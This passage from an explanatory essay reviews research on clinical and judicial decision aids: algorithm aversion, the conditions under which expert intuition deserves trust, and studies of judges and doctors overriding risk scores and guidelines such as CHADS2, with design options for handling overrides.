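A second opinion is also less useful if doctors see it before forming their own. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but the ones that reduced it most got the worst ratings from users. A hospital that chose an aid by staff preference could therefore end up with the one its staff were least likely to question.

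### An accurate aid that nobody uses

The main reply to this is that an accurate aid helps no one if it goes unused. Keswani and colleagues argue that many AI systems may get little use, however well they predict, if people find their reasoning foreign. They claim only that some people and organisations may refuse to let a system with unfamiliar reasoning make high-stakes decisions for them, not that familiar reasoning is always best.

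Psychologists have found some support for this concern in algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

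Findings on moral decisions conflict. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray, who found that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They also cite Candrian and Scherer, who found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, because they thought a machine without motives was less likely to act in its own interests.

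Whether aversion justifies copying the user depends on how much more accurate the alternative is. Suppose the doctor catches 80 of 100 emergencies alone, would catch 84 by always following a familiar aid, and would catch 96 by always following an unfamiliar one. If the doctor follows the unfamiliar aid in only a quarter of cases, chosen more or less at random, the clinic gains a quarter of the extra 16 and catches 84. The familiar aid is therefore better only if the doctor would follow the unfamiliar one in less than a quarter of cases. If the unfamiliar aid would catch only 86, the doctor would have to follow it in two-thirds of cases to catch 84.

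None of the In the Moment experiments measured how often clinicians used an aid on real patients, so they can't show which of these examples is closer to the truth. Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for measuring use, because people may seldom use an aid they rate highly, or may follow one they distrust when they are busy.

A hospital can also reduce aversion without copying anyone's judgment. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The chest-pain clinic could go further by combining the doctor's cost ratio with risk estimates based on outcomes. The aid would then match the doctor's priorities, which are what most of the attributes in DARPA's programme describe.

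## When departing from a protocol improves decisions

Even if a clinic's aid reflects its trusted doctor's priorities, the doctor will sometimes see a patient and think the aid's risk estimate is wrong. A decision to depart from a protocol's or an aid's recommendation is called an override. One argument for relying on experts is that they know when to override, and several research teams have tested this by checking how overrides turned out.

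### When intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what is happening or what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because mistaken and skilled intuitions feel much the same. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in people's intuitions, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about expertise but found that they mostly agreed.

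A strong medical example is a group of nurses who could spot newborns developing life-threatening infections before blood tests showed anything. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and compiled a list of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. This is good evidence for tacit knowledge, but the questioning also made that knowledge explicit enough to teach. The cues went into a training programme for new nurses, and they could also have gone into a protocol.

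Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected those he had picked.

An expert can also be skilled at one task and poor at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein cite an older review that lists court judges and personnel selectors among the occupations in which experienced people performed poorly. It lists nurses and physicians under both good and poor performance. The table applies the two conditions to triage, oncology and bail.

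| Setting | What experts can learn quickly | What they seldom learn |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Which waiting patients get worse within hours | What happened to the patients they sent home |
| Oncology | Which patients tolerate a drug badly | Whether another drug would have kept a patient alive longer |
| Bail | Very little, since a missed court date or new arrest may come months later | Whether the defendants they jailed would have returned to court |

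A triage nurse's hunch that someone in the waiting room is about to collapse deserves a lot of weight. An oncologist's hunch about five-year survival deserves less, and a judge's hunch about a stranger deserves very little. But a formula may outperform even a skilled expert. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to do better when cues are weak, because formulas use them consistently, and when cues are nearly perfect, because people's attention lapses.

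### Judges who overrule a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended jail for about 16% of them. Judges could overrule it for any reason. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

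A judge might overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. To separate these motives, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 85% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would do as well as it did, so a gap suggests a difference in skill. The chest-pain clinic could run a similar check. If the doctor sends home 700 of 1,000 patients, the clinic can compare the number of emergencies among them with the number among the 700 patients with the lowest estimated risk.

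The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given score. The researchers could therefore use the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if every judge did the same.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the plausible range is about 41% to 97%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, counted only new arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. Different views about which offences matter therefore don't explain the judges' poor results.

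The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. They were also generally fairer, with smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. They had no more experience than their colleagues and overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. The only clear difference in background was that they were less likely to be former police officers.

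The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in using facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

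Angelova and colleagues also tried judgmental bootstrapping, which here meant building a model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than this model, just as most of Goldberg's psychologists had done worse than models of their own judgments. The better judges outperformed it, so copying them from those facts alone would have lost much of their skill.

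The better judges probably got most of what they knew from written reports. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, using a report that included an officer's notes on matters such as signs of mental illness. The algorithm did not use those notes, but a current language model could read them. A decision aid that used them might therefore gain some of the advantage that looks like judicial intuition.

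The city would still struggle to decide which judges to trust with overrides. The average judge had about 610 cases and overruled the algorithm in about 110 of them, which was too few to estimate an individual judge's performance reliably. The differences between judges were real, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance). A clinic with a few dozen overrides per doctor will have much less evidence about each doctor than the city had about each judge.

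### Doctors who depart from a stroke guideline

Medicine should suit experts better than bail does, and Kahneman and Klein count it as a fairly regular environment. But some medical decisions give doctors hardly any useful feedback. Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, have a higher risk of stroke. The blood thinner warfarin prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding. Doctors see when a patient on warfarin bleeds, but they can't tell which patients would have had a stroke without it.

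American guidelines from 2006 recommended a blood thinner for patients with a CHADS2 score of two or more. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, followed 113,000 newly diagnosed patients and almost 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system. They took a doctor's first mention of the score in clinical notes as a sign that the doctor had begun using it. After that first mention, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points for patients with high scores. Even so, doctors who knew the score departed from the guidelines in more than 40% of cases.

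To find out whether these departures helped, the researchers applied a machine learning method to data from eight randomised trials to estimate how warfarin's effect varies with patients' characteristics. Warfarin prevented about six strokes a year per 100 people treated for patients near the top of the range, and about three for those near the bottom. The score accounted for roughly half of this variation. If doctors had departed from it because they knew something more, they would have favoured patients who stood to gain more than their scores suggested.

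In the 2021 draft of their study, Abaluck and colleagues report that doctors treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.8% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented. Treating the same number of patients chosen at random would have prevented as many strokes. The table gives the 2022 estimates of what would improve on the doctors' choices.

| Change | Extra strokes prevented per bleed caused |
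|---|---|
| Every doctor knows the score | 1% |
| Doctors follow the score strictly | 14% |
| Doctors strictly follow the best rule that the trial data support | 22% |

The last two rows change which patients are treated but not how many. Most of the possible gain comes from following the existing score, and a better guideline would add less. The size of the gain is less certain than the order of the rows. In an early draft, Abaluck and colleagues estimated that the best rule would prevent 47% more strokes, but by 2021 they had lowered the estimate to 24%.

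Fear of bleeding seems to explain many of the departures. In an older survey that Abaluck and colleagues cite, doctors' estimates of how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain were more than ten times too high. Doctors may also mind causing a bleed more than failing to prevent a stroke. That priority could justify treating fewer patients, but it doesn't explain why doctors chose patients no better than chance would.

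The doctors' best defence is that warfarin may cause more bleeding in frail patients than the trials could detect. Abaluck and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the drug's effect on bleeding varied between patients, but the trials may have included few frail people. They also found that measures of frailty, falls and previous bleeds from the veterans' records explained few of the doctors' choices, which makes the defence less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

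Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding from hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire a yellow applicant while green ones were available. New employees stayed about 15% longer after the firms introduced the test. Managers who made more exceptions to its ratings hired people who left sooner, although managers with useful private knowledge should have been able to do better than the test.

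### Evidence in the physician's favour

Schriger and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies, published in a leading emergency medicine journal, of structured decision aids such as scores for deciding which patients need a scan. Few of the studies had compared the aid with physicians' unaided judgment, and in those that had, the aid was seldom better. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a published score will improve on its doctors' judgment. But an aid that merely equals an experienced physician could still help a junior one, and there are too few comparisons to settle whether such aids generally outperform physicians.

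Differences between the tasks help explain the contrast with Meehl's formulas. Many of the clinicians studied in Meehl's tradition made long-range forecasts from files or test scores. An emergency physician examines the patient, often finds out within hours what was wrong, and can respond to signs that a score with five or six items leaves out.

Studies of drug alerts also seem to favour the physician. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode about half of some 157,000 warnings. Reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, ranging from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for warnings about allergies. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 82% of overrides appropriate. They found harm from the drugs after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and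 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Finkelstein and colleagues, which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Greater knowledge could explain this, but so could overconfidence, and the study didn't directly link the departures to health.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the difference comes from the quality of the rule. Suppose there are only two options and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, so an override helps whenever the rule is wrong. If the rule is wrong in 80% of cases, as some drug alerts may be, a doctor who overrides it at random will be right 80% of the time. If it is wrong in only 10%, random overrides will be right 10% of the time. For overrides to help as often as they harm, the doctor must be nine times as likely to override the rule when it is wrong as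 when it is right. A high share of appropriate overrides may therefore reflect poor alerts more than skilled doctors.

An override is easier to justify when it guards against the more harmful error. Suppose the clinic's aid sends home patients whose risk averages 4%, and the doctor refers some of them anyway. If missing a case is 10 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, referral is worthwhile above a risk of 9.1%, so the doctor only needs to pick out patients with a little more than twice that average risk. A clinic that weighs the errors this way could reasonably let its staff override the aid more freely to refer a patient than to send one home.

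A newer rule isn't always better. The successor to CHADS2 also accounts for vascular disease, which does affect how much patients gain from warfarin. But Abaluck and colleagues found that following the new score strictly would prevent slightly fewer strokes than following CHADS2, for the same number of bleeds, because the new score gives vascular disease too much weight.

Overrides also depend on information that the expert has and the rule leaves out. *Thromboprophylaxis for Patients with High-risk Atrial Fibrillation and Flutter* lists the most common reasons that emergency doctors recorded for not prescribing a blood thinner, including the patient's refusal and the return of a normal heart rhythm. CHADS2 includes neither. Refusal is a good reason to depart from a guideline, but it can't account for most departures if patients usually accept. In one older study that Abaluck and colleagues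 cite, 93% of patients who were offered warfarin took it.

Even an expert with useful knowledge may override the wrong cases, because blame and recent events influence the choice. In 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The judges already had the risk predictions, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that releases without money bail still rose by about 50%. Another version of the study puts the rise at 30% to 40% for borderline cases. Albright attributes the rise to judges taking less of the blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation.

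Elections also affect when judges override recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, so public scrutiny changed the judges' overrides without making them more accurate.

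### Designs that leave room for departures

A hospital can make the protocol the default and ask for a written reason whenever someone departs from it. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomised trial at 47 primary care practices. In some practices, when doctors went against guidelines by prescribing antibiotics for colds and similar infections, the software asked them to type a justification that would appear in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% of visits in those practices, and from 24% to 13% in practices without the prompt. This is strong evidence that having to give a reason discourages bad departures, but weaker evidence that doctors will still depart from a protocol when they should, because they seldom have a good reason to give antibiotics for a cold.

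Removing the option to override a protocol can be dangerous. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that came close to blocking doctors from ordering warfarin together with an antibiotic that increases its effect. Doctors who saw the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% under the hospital's usual checks. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

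Another option is to require a second person to approve departures. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, officers who prepared the reports could recommend an override only if a supervisor agreed. They recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always to jail someone the algorithm would have released. The researchers didn't score these overrides separately, but the pattern suggests that requiring approval may favour departures that protect the institution, because jailing a defendant unnecessarily doesn't show up in crime statistics.

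Uneven overrides can also undo the consistency a protocol is meant to provide. In Kentucky, judges in places with more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendation less often. This widened the gap between Black and white defendants who had the same risk score and recommendation.

Recording reasons would make such patterns easier to find, but doctors don't reliably record them without being asked. Duke Health describes a study of people with atrial fibrillation who had strokes, in which more than two-thirds of those who had received inadequate preventive treatment had no documented reason for it. If the chest-pain clinic logged each override with its reason and tracked what happened to the patient, it could learn whether "looked grey and sweaty" predicts emergencies. If it does, the clinic could add the sign to the protocol for all patients.

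A clinic could also follow the protocol wherever it gives a definite answer and use an expert's priorities only where it leaves a choice. For example, the 2006 guidelines on atrial fibrillation recommended aspirin for patients with a stroke-risk score of 0 and a blood thinner for those with 2 or more, but allowed either for a score of 1. An aid could follow the guidelines for scores of 0 and of 2 or more, and for a score of 1 apply the doctor's view, or preferably the patient's, of how much worse a stroke is than a bleed.

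At the chest-pain clinic, the protocol might require referral above 20% risk and waiting below 5%, with the trusted doctor's cost ratio deciding the cases in between. The patient at 12% would go to hospital. If the aid had also learned the doctor's bias against referring women, the protocol would prevent it from sending home a woman at 25%, but the aid could still treat women unfairly in the middle band. None of these override studies tested this arrangement. Its value would depend heavily on how wide the clinic made the middle band, and it would do little good if the protocol left those cases open because nobody knew the risks.
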